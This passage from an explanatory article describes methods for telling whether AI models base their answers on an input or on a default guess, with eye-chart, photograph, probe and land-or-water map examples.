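| tent | 60% mountain, 40% house |
| house | 92% mountain, 8% tent |
| mountain | 88% house, 12% tent |

This applies to sampled answers, since greedy decoding would give only "mountain". If the model instead mistakes tents for houses and houses for tents, and rarely answers "mountain", their similar shapes are probably misleading it.

The eye-chart results contain both patterns. Gemini in fast mode read the chart of right-pointing letters almost perfectly, but got only 11% correct on the left-pointing chart, 1.4% on the downward one and none on the upward one. "Right" made up 59% of its wrong answers. A default answer of "right" would produce these results, though nobody checked which direction Gemini names when the chart is blank. Claude in its fast mode read the left, right and downward charts well. Most of its errors came from the upward chart, which it read as pointing down,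 and "down" made up 80% of its errors overall. It seems to have confused up with down rather than favored "down" in general.

Wrong answers can carry information about the picture. Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, showed GPT-4o photographs of people's eyes and asked which of four words described each person's state of mind. Its errors were more consistent than people's and revealed more about which expression the photograph showed. That alone doesn't rule out guessing, because each photograph came with its own four words, so a model with fixed preferences among words would also make different errors for different photographs.

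Turning the photographs upside down gives better evidence, because GPT-4o's errors changed while the words stayed the same. When it misjudged a threatening look, it tended to answer "angry" for upright eyes and "scared" for inverted ones. The photograph therefore influenced its wrong answers, and fixing these errors requires reading the photographs better rather than correcting the prior.

### Explanations and internal probes

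A model's own explanation can't reliably replace these counts. Earlier examples included detailed explanations of misread letters and findings from X-rays the model never received. Even a correct answer can come with a faulty explanation. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a model answered a counting question correctly although its written reasoning miscounted the objects. It gave the same answer after an edit had made that answer wrong.

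A model's explanation of its answer can suggest what to test next. If the model writes that it recognized a tent by its flap, the tester can erase the flap and ask again. The explanation is more likely to be right if the answer changes, and less likely if the model still answers "tent".

Probes of a model's internal activity can also mislead by finding information that the answer doesn't use. Laubrock gave models statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and trained probes to tell true from false. The probes were right almost every time in all the models, yet several base models answered poorly. When the same models judged whether a text came from a person or an AI, the probes separated the texts well, but the models' answers often ranked them the wrong way round. A probe that detects "tent" therefore doesn't show that the model's answer was based on the tent.

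A model can also be more sensitive to the input than its answers suggest. In an earlier trial, Laubrock asked four commercial models about chat messages, and each labeled at most 16% of the AI-written ones as AI, which is nearly a constant answer. But Claude Opus 4.6 also rated its confidence, and it rated an AI message above a human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, which corresponds to a *d*′ between 0.7 and 1.8. Asking for a rating, or reading the probabilities where a service provides them, can reveal sensitivity that a strong response bias conceals.

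To show that a model's answer uses some internal information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes. They also need to repeat the test with a blank input as a control. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026), such a change affected answers about real images, but the effect nearly disappeared with a blank image.

### Land or water

Testing a model across the whole range of an input can make a default answer easy to see. Willison (2025) described one such test, "How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?", by the blogger henry. Henry gave language models one pair of coordinates at a time, asked whether the place was land or water, and colored a map according to the answers. The map showed the probability of land for models whose probabilities were available. For other models, it showed the result of four answers sampled at a temperature of 1.

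The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, answered "land" everywhere. It would have been right if asked only about Paris, but the map of its answers shows immediately that its *d*′, a measure of how well it distinguishes land from water, is zero. Always answering "water" would have been right more often, since water covers about 71% of the Earth.

A model three times that size put most of the land in the northeast of the map. At 7 billion parameters, separate masses appeared roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania belong, and larger models drew recognizable continents. The early masses had smooth edges, whereas a model that had only memorized town coordinates should have produced scattered dots of land. These models had therefore probably learned something general about which regions are land.

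One of the maps also had a faint cross along the points where latitude and longitude were the same number. The model's answers there depended on the input, but on the matching numbers rather than on geography. A test that measured only whether the answers varied would have counted this in the model's favor.

A map made from four samples per point can only show 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A model that assigns 90% probability to "land" gives that answer all four times in 66% of cases, so the map often exaggerates its certainty. Points spaced evenly in degrees are also closer together near the poles, so a score would need to weight them by area. A poor map doesn't prove that a model has learned little geography, since many people who could sketch the continents would struggle to say what lies at 15° north, 13° east.

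The tester can do the same with drawings, for example by raising the door flap of a large tent one row at a time, from nothing to full height, and plotting the probability of "tent" at each step. A flat line means that the flap has no effect, and a flat line at the level of the blank version is strong evidence for a default answer. Irregular jumps suggest noise or changes in tokenization, which the tester can check for with repeated runs and neutral edits.

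If a model's answers change in a single step as the input changes gradually, that doesn't count as guessing. When Dong and colleagues varied how much good or harm an action would do along a scale, most models' "yes" answers jumped at one point and stayed level on either side. The models responded to whether an action was harmful but hardly to how much it helped. A model might likewise treat a flap as either present or absent and still base its answer on the drawing.
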